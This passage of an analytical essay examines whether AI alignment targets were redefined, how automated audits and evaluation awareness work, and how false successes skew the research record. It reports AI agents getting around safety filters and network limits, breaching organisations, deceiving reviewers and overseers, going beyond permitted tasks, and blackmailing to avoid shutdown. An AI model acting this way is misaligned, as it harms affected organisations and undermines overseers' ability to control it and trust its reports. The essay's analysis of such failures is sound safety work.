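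Bensinger recalled that in 2014 MIRI's researchers used "value specification" for whatever would remain once people could make an AI reliably maximise something simple, such as the amount of diamond in the world. They considered this a smallish but real part of alignment. He conceded that their terminology had probably been needlessly confusing. In his reply to Barnett, Soares said that choosing what to aim at was less than a fifth of the problem. These accounts support Barnett's claim that specification was part of the problem, but both men described it as a smaller part than a listener to the 2017 talk would probably have guessed.

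Barnett's case is weaker on whether GPT-4 meets the target. The Arbital page requires the true value of any possible universe, while Barnett requires only the judgement of an ordinary person. He defends this lower standard by citing an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that he was not demanding perfect values, only an AI that very probably won't kill everyone. But even a modest aim may need a specification that a powerful system can't exploit. Barnett first describes the task as specifying a function "that can be optimized safely", then adopts the more lenient criterion that a solution is adequate if it is about as good as humans. GPT-4's sensible answers are evidence that it meets the human standard, but they don't show that anyone could safely optimise them.

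MIRI's researchers were also wrong about the order of events, and they have partly admitted it. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. Barnett suspects that they expected language understanding to arrive just before general AI, too late to help with alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language abilities so early. Yudkowsky says that MIRI did not foresee GPT-4 and so never worded its old explanations to prevent this misreading. Neither man thinks the surprise is evidence that the central problem is much easier.

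### The robot that doesn't break the vase

In a separate discussion, Barnett made a similar argument about alignment researchers in general, using Shah and Krasheninnikov's 2019 post as his example. He imagined that by 2029 someone had built a robot that cleans a room well, breaks nothing and lets people switch it off. He thought a reader of the post would naturally conclude that a substantial part of the problem had been solved, but he predicted that many people on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, would say nobody had ever thought this part was hard.

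When Shah joined the field in late 2017, he thought the problem was to construct a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes for an AI to maximise, and that the fragility of human values was a key difficulty. He now calls this view clearly wrong. He dates most of his change of mind to 2019, before GPT-4, and points to a recorded conversation from that August. He also warned against reading too much into papers and posts for a machine learning audience, because authors often left out their real motives in case a reviewer who did not believe in general AI might reject the work. The warning is reasonable, but it means that some of the published record is a poor guide to what worried its authors.

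Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI in those years, said he had expected AI systems to become good at predicting human approval long before they became dangerous. He had repeatedly written that his main worries were systems whose proposals people could not understand and systems that behaved well until they could safely rebel. By 2017 he also expected training on human feedback to work well for language models, though he admits that this is not clear from his public writing. He wrongly expected extended training by trial and error to soon account for most of the computing power spent on a system. He thought such training would make alignment harder, so he became more optimistic when it mattered less than he had predicted.

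Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, pointed to a comment by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, on an earlier proposal for protecting vases. Demski had warned that methods that work for cleaning robots might fail for very intelligent systems, and that a large literature on such methods could make things worse. Dai added that his list of the main sources of AI risk had 30 entries in 2019, and that this problem was only part of one entry.

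Barnett replied that it was part of the third entry. He also said that Demski had doubted whether the method would work for superintelligence, not predicted that the robot would be easy to build. That distinction seems right. Someone who considers a problem unimportant hasn't predicted how hard it is and need not change their view much when somebody solves it, but they also can't claim to have foreseen the solution.

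### When a stricter target is fair

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan discussed similar disputes in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He argued that scientists' standards for an acceptable solution rise over time, and he considered this healthy. In one of his examples, Aristotle explained why bodies fall and why they speed up, and scholars took his answers seriously for about two thousand years. Galileo and Newton wanted a theory to explain the regular way falling bodies speed up, which Aristotle's did not. Laudan preferred to say that the standard for a solution had risen, not that the problem had changed.

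Imre Lakatos described more suspicious changes in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which follows an imaginary class discussing a formula for solids with flat faces:

$$V-E+F=2$$

Here *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, *V* − *E* + *F* is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the formula can declare that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron and dismiss every later exception in the same way. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. In concept-stretching, critics widen a term to cover cases its users never had in mind, then present those cases as refutations. One of Lakatos's characters points out that it can be hard to tell which has happened. A defender who seems to be narrowing a term may be keeping its old meaning while the critic widens it.

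In the alignment dispute, MIRI's critics accuse its researchers of something like monster-barring, because they seem to dismiss each success as irrelevant to the real problem. MIRI's defenders say the critics are doing something like concept-stretching when they apply claims about superintelligence to a chatbot.

Neither philosopher proposed a test for such cases, but their work suggests three questions:

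- Was the stricter target on record before the success that it excludes? A monster-barrer writes the definition after seeing the exception.
- Do the people who hold the stricter target still credit the old one as met? On Laudan's account, an answer can be a real achievement by the standards of its time.
- Did they announce the change? If not, readers will compare verdicts that rest on different standards.

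The questions need a small adjustment when someone loosens a target. The credit question then becomes whether that person still lists the stricter target as unmet. Good answers show only that a restatement was fair, and the worry itself can still be mistaken even if someone wrote it down in 2007.

### How the two sides do on this test

| Question | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
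| Was the target on record? | Yes, by 2016, for making a system care | Not clearly; the ordinary person's standard is his reading of older texts |
| Do they give the old target its due? | Only partly | Yes; he says specification is not fully solved and makes no claim that GPT-4 cares |
| Did they announce a change? | They deny that there was one | Yes; he defines "adequate" and says his later restatement differs from the post |

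MIRI's researchers have a good case on the date, but they give too little credit to the evidence from GPT-4. Bensinger grants that GPT-4 provides some evidence about how complex human values are, though he thinks it is weak because GPT-4 can learn many complicated things. Yudkowsky concedes even less in his comparison with ball bearings. Christiano, who shares some of his concerns, said he was frustrated that Yudkowsky had not acknowledged how different 2023 looked from what his writing would lead people to expect.

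A reader who reviewed Barnett's post a year later thought that the whole community had changed its mind and that some members had forgotten doing so. According to this reviewer, people in 2007 thought it was impossible to get even approximate human values into a convenient form without first building a dangerous superintelligence, but by 2023 they knew that a language model could do it. This is one person's memory, but it matches the texts on specification better than a flat denial that the community changed its mind.

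Barnett does well on openness, but he measures GPT-4 against a standard that MIRI's researchers had not clearly accepted, and then asks them to concede that it nearly meets that standard. His restatement a year later avoids some of this problem. It argues that many people around 2015 expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually act on what the user means. This claim is easier to test because it concerns behaviour, but it has less bearing on superintelligence because Barnett applies it only to current models.

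The charge that MIRI redefined the problem is therefore wrong about getting an AI to care about human values, which MIRI's researchers had clearly named as a difficulty years earlier. The charge is partly right about specifying those values, which they had also called a problem and now tend to play down. Barnett also wanted to see earlier predictions that roughly human-level systems would reliably do what people intend and that trouble would start only at superintelligence. The replies contained nothing that specific, though Christiano's published expectations come close. GPT-4 doesn't refute MIRI's central claim, but MIRI's researchers can't claim to have predicted its behavior either.

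Shah does best on the test because he states his old view, calls it wrong and says when he changed it. However, he wrote the account afterwards and admits that it makes his thinking look tidier than it was.

### Fixing the target in advance

In a 2025 essay that opens his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to define success in advance, beginning with two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases, whether or not anyone chooses to use it that way. He defines superintelligent AI as vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task.

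Solving the problem requires both goals and two further steps. People must build superintelligent agents, and they must be able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely. Carlsmith has separate names for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Is loss of control avoided? | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Can people safely use their main abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | No | Yes or no | Yes or no |
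| Avoided | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Handled | Yes | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks |
| Solved | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the main benefits are available |

By this definition, people were still avoiding the problem in 2025, because nobody had built such agents. A chatbot's behavior, however good, can't show that anyone has solved it.

Carlsmith also lists stricter standards that he does not require. His solution need not work for AIs of unlimited ability, keep pace with reckless competitors or give the AIs perfect motives. It need not protect people permanently, or even for the first few decades. Someone could therefore solve the problem in his sense and lose control later. He accepts this because a solution would give people safe, superintelligent help in meeting the stricter standards. Critics may find the definition too lenient, but he is open about what it leaves out.

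The definition requires people only to come within a rough range of the "main benefits", so they could disagree about whether they had met it. It also gives no way to score partial progress before superintelligence exists, which is what Barnett and MIRI were arguing about. Carlsmith sees a case for an earlier milestone, which is to get safe help from less capable systems that could still greatly improve AI safety. This milestone resembles Leike's proposal to aim for an automated alignment researcher. Developers could test for it much sooner, but they would first have to say how much help is enough.

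## Frontier models' alignment scores and what happened afterwards

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligent system is safe, but developers score the alignment of new models before releasing them. The scores of Anthropic's models improved greatly between early 2025 and September 2026. But from July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed several cases in which their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions.

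### How an automated audit works

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike explains the main test, automated auditing, which uses three language models. An auditor model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a system that will be shut down unless it harms people, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A third model then reads the exchange and scores it. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment to date.

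According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's version of the audit, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scores roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The auditor can play the user, make up the results of the model's tool use, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

An audit is stricter than a fixed list of prompts because the auditor reacts to what the model does. But people still choose the scenarios in advance, and the judge can miss failures. A random sample of 2,300 ordinary uses would be too small to rule out rare failures. The auditor may find them much sooner because it searches for them, but nobody can convert its score into a failure rate for ordinary use.

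### The gains of 2025

Early in 2025, Leike was worried about models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and most such models were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being discontinued. He wrote an internal Anthropic memo about this, which he now says did not age well.

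Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on the automated audit than the two Claude models released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still, and Anthropic called it a "broadly well-aligned model" in its system card, which reports the model's tests. Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5. He adds that fixed tests and users' impressions agreed with the audit results.

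Leike's most striking claim is that agentic misalignment went to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. The term usually refers to an AI agent deliberately harming people for its own ends, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. To reduce it, Anthropic made examples for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model, which scores answers during training.

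If that is right, a fairly simple intervention fixed a serious problem, at least on the test. But Leike doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't work out how high the true rate could still be. A zero is also less impressive when developers have trained the model on similar situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, partly addresses this. Except where marked, the alignment tests it reports don't reuse tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, and many cover behaviour that training did not directly target.

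Leike also points out that training can just as easily make a model worse. He thinks it would be pretty easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude. A good score therefore applies only to the version Anthropic tested.

### Whether models know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the tests, and misbehaves at rate *r* in those and at rate *q* in the others. The measured rate is then

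$$m=a\,r+(1-a)\,q$$

If the model recognises 80% of tests as tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the others, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate could be 10%.

Leike offers some evidence that evaluation awareness was not the main reason for the gains. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed training data that caused much of the model's evaluation awareness. In the example, lowering recognition from 80% to 20% would raise the measured rate from 2% to 8%. Opus 4.5 instead became much less aware and much less misaligned. Anthropic also estimated the effect with white-box methods, which examine a model's internal computations. Leike concludes that awareness played a fairly minor part compared with the real progress, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

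The conclusion is reasonable, but removing the data was not a controlled experiment. Other changes in training could have improved the model's behaviour at the same time, and that improvement could have outweighed any misbehaviour that the lower awareness exposed.

By 2026, Claude models were saying more and more often during tests that they suspected they were being tested. Opus 5, released in July, did so less often than three other recent Claude models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Counting such remarks also misses some cases, because Anthropic found with white-box methods that Opus 5 sometimes seemed to recognise that it was being graded without mentioning it. As its main precaution, Anthropic runs some audits in real working environments with its own code, which are harder to tell from normal work. The company thinks it unlikely that awareness of being tested significantly undermined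 its overall conclusions about Opus 5. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What Leike considers unsolved

Leike says current alignment work is "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they no longer can, he expects the work to resemble improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, where it is difficult to say what a good answer is, but he reports little progress on them. He calls aligning superintelligence unsolved.

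His own, more modest goal is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his team, and that the team would trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work out how to align superintelligence. He thinks building such a model is much easier than aligning superintelligence directly, because researchers can check work in their own field.

This is a more lenient criterion, but Leike is open about the change and still lists the harder goal as unmet. Developers can test part of the new goal by comparing a model's research with people's, but he doesn't say what would show that the model deserves more trust than the researchers. A commenter on his post argued that human scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same subtle mistake. The same could happen in an audit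 if the auditor and the judge are closely related to the model under test.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The experiment with automated researchers that Anthropic summarised in its 2026 post is an early test of Leike's plan. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small, openly available models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

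For each benchmark, the score was the share of safety headroom closed, with the untrained model's score as the baseline:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the score is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

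There was no pass mark, so "mitigated" means the failure became significantly less common than in the untrained model. In two sycophancy runs with the full set-up, the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, which is useful progress but leaves most of the measured problem in place.

The tests for overfitting were fairly strict. Each failure had an additional benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose which leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer independent evidence for those methods. They therefore evaluated them with Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The results of training against only one benchmark did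 not carry over, which supports using several.

In another test, closer to a company's real work, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was optimising the Petri score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

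Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation.

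They chose ten widely studied failures that a deployed model could plausibly show. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that an agent has nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Unauthorised actions, July to September 2026

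In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that later investigations found unauthorised activity targeting United Nations and Australian government systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, said in its August report on the Hugging Face attack that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

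On 24 July Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 5 system card several cases in which the model, during internal use, had tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain access to a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A week later, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

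OpenAI reported another case on 25 September. Five days earlier, a research model that was supposed to be offline during training had reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

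### A better score and a worse rating

Between July and September, Anthropic's audit scores improved while its rating of the risk from misalignment got worse.

| | Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Anthropic's best overall score so far | Best score of any model so far |
| Alignment risk | "Very low" | "Low" |
| What the rating covers | Significant harm that misaligned actions make possible | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |

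The second rating, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 takes from the August Risk Report, is less reassuring, most likely because of the incidents disclosed that summer. The descriptions in the last row also differ, and neither label has a number attached, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its estimate changed. The labels have caused confusion even inside the company. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had said "low" where the detailed section said "very low".

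A better audit score and a worse rating can both be accurate, because the audit measures how a model behaves in simulated scenarios, while the rating also depends on how capable the model is, how much access it has and how likely people are to stop it in time. The Risk Report's argument has eight main claims, and the alignment assessment supports one of the four parts of the third claim.

Anthropic rated Opus 5's risk largely by comparing it with an earlier model, Fable 5. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no more worrying behaviour, so the company concluded that its risk was no higher. This method saves work, but any mistake in the earlier rating carries over to the new one. The practice seems to have continued with the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes that model's risk update as a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment.

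Outside testing did not settle whether the Opus 5.5 scores were right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions that METR tested the model before release. But METR (2026) looked at whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, and states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment.

### Whether the events contradict the scores

Opus 5 is the best case for comparison because Anthropic published both an audit and monitoring results for it. It had the company's best overall audit score, yet it sometimes tried to get around restrictions in internal use. In the detailed audit results, reckless behaviour had fallen significantly, but Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. The audit had therefore picked up the kind of failure that appeared in internal use, but the overall score did not show it.

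Anthropic adds that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. If so, these cases don't contradict a claim that models no longer resort to blackmail to protect themselves. They do show that Claude doesn't reliably stay within its permissions, though neither Leike nor the system card claims that it does. The breaches of three organisations are harder to reconcile with "essentially 0", because the models involved came after Sonnet 4.5. They count against it if "agentic misalignment" includes serious harm done in pursuit of an assigned task, but Leike doesn't say in his post whether it does.

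A tiny rate can also add up to many failures. At 0.01%, a million model outputs would include 100 unauthorised attempts. In the Opus 5 card's prompt injection results for coding tasks, only 0.56% of attacks succeeded without additional safeguards, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. Anthropic reports both figures, which is much more informative than giving the percentage alone.

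The attack on Hugging Face falls further outside what the published scores cover. Leike's comparison included GPT-5.2, but his post predates the models OpenAI was testing in July. The attack also involved hundreds of agents working at once, which an audit of one model in one conversation may not reproduce. Anthropic's audit also covered few situations with several agents. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, the company asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment section. The review recommended acknowledging this gap, and Anthropic said it planned to add more of these situations.

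For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The company announced this change, which makes the criterion stricter. The new scenarios should help catch repeats of known incidents, but they can't cover kinds of incident nobody has seen yet. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the limits it is given.

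A model with the best audit score can still do worse than others on some safety tests. When Anthropic compared models in coding and computer-use tests without its usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so the two results may have the same cause.

### A model that did not pass

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September because the model had done badly in internal safety tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite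 meet the bar" on these points.

The model had also improved, in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI abandoned a planned release, although it could have emphasised the improvement or relaxed its standard. According to Asianet Newsable, the company will keep the underlying model for further training.

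The criterion held in this case, but outsiders can't judge how strict it was because OpenAI has not said what failure rate it would have accepted. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did reach customers. The UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, Mint reports. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure in September, with a Senate hearing on rogue AI due that week and Florida's attorney general asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks, so it may have been more cautious than usual.

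### Limits of the evidence from incidents

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of how models behave, because it also depends on how many incidents companies detect and choose to disclose. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, detects 90% of them and reports them all, for a total of 18. Another has 100 incidents, detects 30% and reports a third of those, for a total of 10. The second company reports fewer incidents although it had five times as many. Better monitoring can also make a company's figures look worse over time. OpenAI introduced a system meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes, and Rai reports that OpenAI's review of earlier tests could turn up further incidents.

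Most of the disclosed incidents also happened during training or testing, where conditions differ from a customer's normal use. The companies have not said how many comparable tasks their agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the disclosures or tell whether newer models are safer per task. A partial exception is Opus 5, whose failure rate covers only monitored use inside Anthropic.

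Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no attempts to evade oversight. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that was good at either would leave few signs. To estimate how much goes undetected, a company could plant known examples of such behaviour in its records and count how many its monitors catch. It could then correct the observed rate for missed cases and compare it with the same model's behaviour on similar tasks in an audit.

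## How false successes distort what the record says about effort

False successes can make safety problems look more responsive to effort than they are, or hide a real effect of effort. They can also distort people's estimates of how much danger remains.

### What people conclude from progress so far

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls risk "very elastic", an economics term for a quantity that responds strongly to changes in another. According to Transformer, he has written that existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% if there were the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time for safety work different amounts of political will might allow, from ten years under strong international cooperation to between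 two and nine months if a leading company uses its lead over competitors. The effort he has in mind therefore includes slowing down and coordinating as well as research, so a list of solved research problems could support only part of his view.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and he expects current methods to be enough. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he bases this on encouraging results. In one, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He also finds that models cheat on tasks less than he expected, and that each release seems to reduce the problem. A reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 still cheated on 35% of impossible tasks when the prompt told it not to.

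In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that he stands by the lower figure even without further progress on alignment, and that he finds current models more aligned than he expected.

Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple are judging how much danger remains, while Greenblatt is judging how much difference more effort would make. Evidence for one judgement may not help with the other. For instance, Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger systems had worked better than he expected, although people had put in less effort than he had hoped. This suggests that the problem is easier than he had thought, but we can learn little from it about what extra effort would achieve, because the methods did well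 without it.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to estimate the problem's difficulty by comparing progress with effort. Relying largely on estimates by language models, it puts the effort so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, and it guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. It also estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took more than three million. If progress is proportional to effort, solving alignment would take 18,000 to 270,000 person-years in total. But if half of the apparent progress is false, alignment is only 5% to 10% done, and the total doubles to between 36,000 and 540,000 person-years.

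### A model of the record

Suppose a record covers many problems and marks each one as solved or unsolved. Let *s* be the share that people have really solved. Let *a* be the chance that they declare a solved problem solved, and *f* the chance that they declare an unsolved one solved. Every declared success is either real or false, so the declared share *d* is

$$d=s\,a+(1-s)\,f$$

Take 100 problems with *s* = 0.3, *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4. People have solved 30 of them and declare 27 of those solved. They also declare 28 of the 70 unsolved problems solved, so the record contains 55 successes. Anyone who knows *a* and *f* can work backwards from the declared share to the true one:

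$$d-f=s\,(a-f)\;\Rightarrow\; s=\frac{d-f}{a-f}$$

Here that gives (0.55 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.3, as it should. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to correct the share of people who test positive for a disease. In their terms, *a* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* is its specificity.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to HIV tests of pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 rapid tests, 12 (5.3%) were positive. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave the right answer for 96.9% of people without HIV. These rates give a corrected estimate of 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the earlier study included only 32 people without HIV. Edwards and colleagues think the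 lack of good information about error rates may be the main reason researchers so rarely make the correction. This information is also missing for safety problems, where *f* matters a great deal and nobody has measured it well.

The formula is undefined when *a* equals *f*, because the denominator is zero. Solved and unsolved problems then pass the criterion equally often, so passing doesn't help distinguish them. Some assumed error rates also give impossible answers. For example, if people declare 20% of problems solved, assuming that *a* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.4 gives a true share of −40%. Edwards and colleagues take such a result to mean that the assumed rates don't fit the data. As long as *a* is larger than *f*, *f* can't exceed the declared share, so a low declared share shows that *f* is low even without retesting.

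Retest failure rates, like those for image defences, are only a rough guide to *f*, since the retesters started from declared successes and not from unsolved problems. What they estimate is *q*, the share of declared successes that are false. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the matching formula for medical tests, which in the notation used here is

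$$1-q=\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,f}$$

The denominator is the declared share *d*, so *s* = *d*(1 − *q*)/*a*. In the example, 28 of the 55 declared successes are false, which leaves 27 real ones, and dividing 0.27 by 0.9 gives 0.3 again. This formula doesn't use *f*, but it works only for a random sample of claims, and none of the image retests had one.

### How a record can create or hide an effect of effort

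Someone who wants to estimate effort-sensitivity from the record would compare problems that have had a lot of work with problems that have had little. If the error rates are the same for both groups, the comparison is biased in a predictable way. Writing 1 for the much-studied problems and 0 for the neglected ones,

$$d_1-d_0=(a-f)(s_1-s_0)$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, a real difference of 20 percentage points appears as 10. These errors make effort look less useful than it is, but they can't create an effect where none exists, and they can reverse one only if *f* is larger than *a*.

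If *f* differs between the groups, almost anything can happen. The following cases are made up, and *a* is 0.9 in all of them.

| Case | Problems | Really solved | *f* | Declared solved | Declared successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort has no effect | Much studied | 30% | 0.4 | 55% | 49% |
| Effort has no effect | Neglected | 30% | 0.1 | 34% | 79% |
| Effort helps | Much studied | 50% | 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
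| Effort helps | Neglected | 30% | 0.4 | 55% | 49% |

In the case where effort has no effect, the recorded success rate is still 21 points higher for the much-studied problems, so a reader would conclude that effort helps. Where effort does help, the recorded rate for the much-studied problems is five points lower, even though people have solved many more of them.

Correcting the record with a single average error rate can distort it further. If a reader applies *f* = 0.25 to both groups in the case with no effect, the formula gives 46% for the much-studied problems and 14% for the neglected ones, so the spurious gap grows from 21 points to 32. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating error rates separately for each group when the rates may differ.

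There are reasons to expect *f* to rise with attention. A popular problem has more teams, more benchmarks and more methods, and somebody only has to pass one test to announce a success. If an inadequate method has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one of *k* tests is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

That is about 10% for two tests and 40% for ten, close to the values of *f* in the table. Real tests overlap, so the increase would be slower.

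But a popular problem also attracts critics. Few people would attack a defence that nobody uses or cites, whereas a well-known image defence is likely to be attacked several times within a year or two. If critics remove false claims from the record faster than enthusiasts add them, *f* falls as attention grows. The same problem might go through both phases, with a burst of claims followed by years of retests. Without measurements of *f* for both popular and less popular problems, a reader can't tell which way the comparison is biased or by how much.

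### What one declared success is worth

Many people don't compare groups. They hear that researchers have solved a problem that once looked hard, and become more optimistic about the next one. How much more optimistic they should be depends on how likely the announcement would have been if most of these problems were intractable.

Suppose a reader is choosing between two hypotheses, that people really solve half of such problems (*s* = 0.5) or only a tenth (*s* = 0.1). With *a* = 0.9 again, the chance that a given problem gets declared solved is:

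| *f* | If *s* = 0.5 | If *s* = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 13.5% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 54% | 1.3 to 1 |

A reader who first thought the hypotheses equally likely should put 78% on the optimistic one after a single declared success if *f* is 0.05. If *f* is 0.5, the reader should put only 56% on it, so the announcement hardly changes their view.

More announcements strengthen the evidence for the optimistic hypothesis, but slowly. With *f* = 0.5, five independent successes favour it by about 3.7 to 1, roughly as much as one success under the stricter criterion. Successes are also seldom independent. Five methods that passed the same weak benchmark may have exploited the same weakness, in which case the fifth success adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

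A lenient criterion also changes which entries in the record are most informative. With *f* = 0.5, a problem still listed as unsolved favours the pessimistic hypothesis by 46% to 30%, or about 1.5 to 1. This is slightly stronger evidence than a declared success provides for the optimistic hypothesis, because the problem remains unsolved even by an easy test.

The same reasoning applies to Garriga-Alonso's list. He was surprised that training against a lie detector worked so easily, which is appropriate if the result would have been unlikely in a world where honesty is hard to train. The detector is one possible weak point. The researchers didn't update it during training, and Garriga-Alonso takes its continued success as a sign that the model hadn't learned to evade it. The result is strong evidence for that setting if the 5% comes from checking the model's statements against the facts. But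 if the figure depended on the detector's own verdicts, a model that had learned to fool the detector could have scored just as well.

### When stricter criteria hide progress

So far *a* has been 0.9, so people have recognised nearly every real success. Stricter criteria can lower it. Suppose that over ten years the share of really solved problems rises from 20% to 50%. Over the same period people tighten their criteria, so that *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and *f* from 0.3 to 0.02:

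| | Really solved | *a* | *f* | Declared solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
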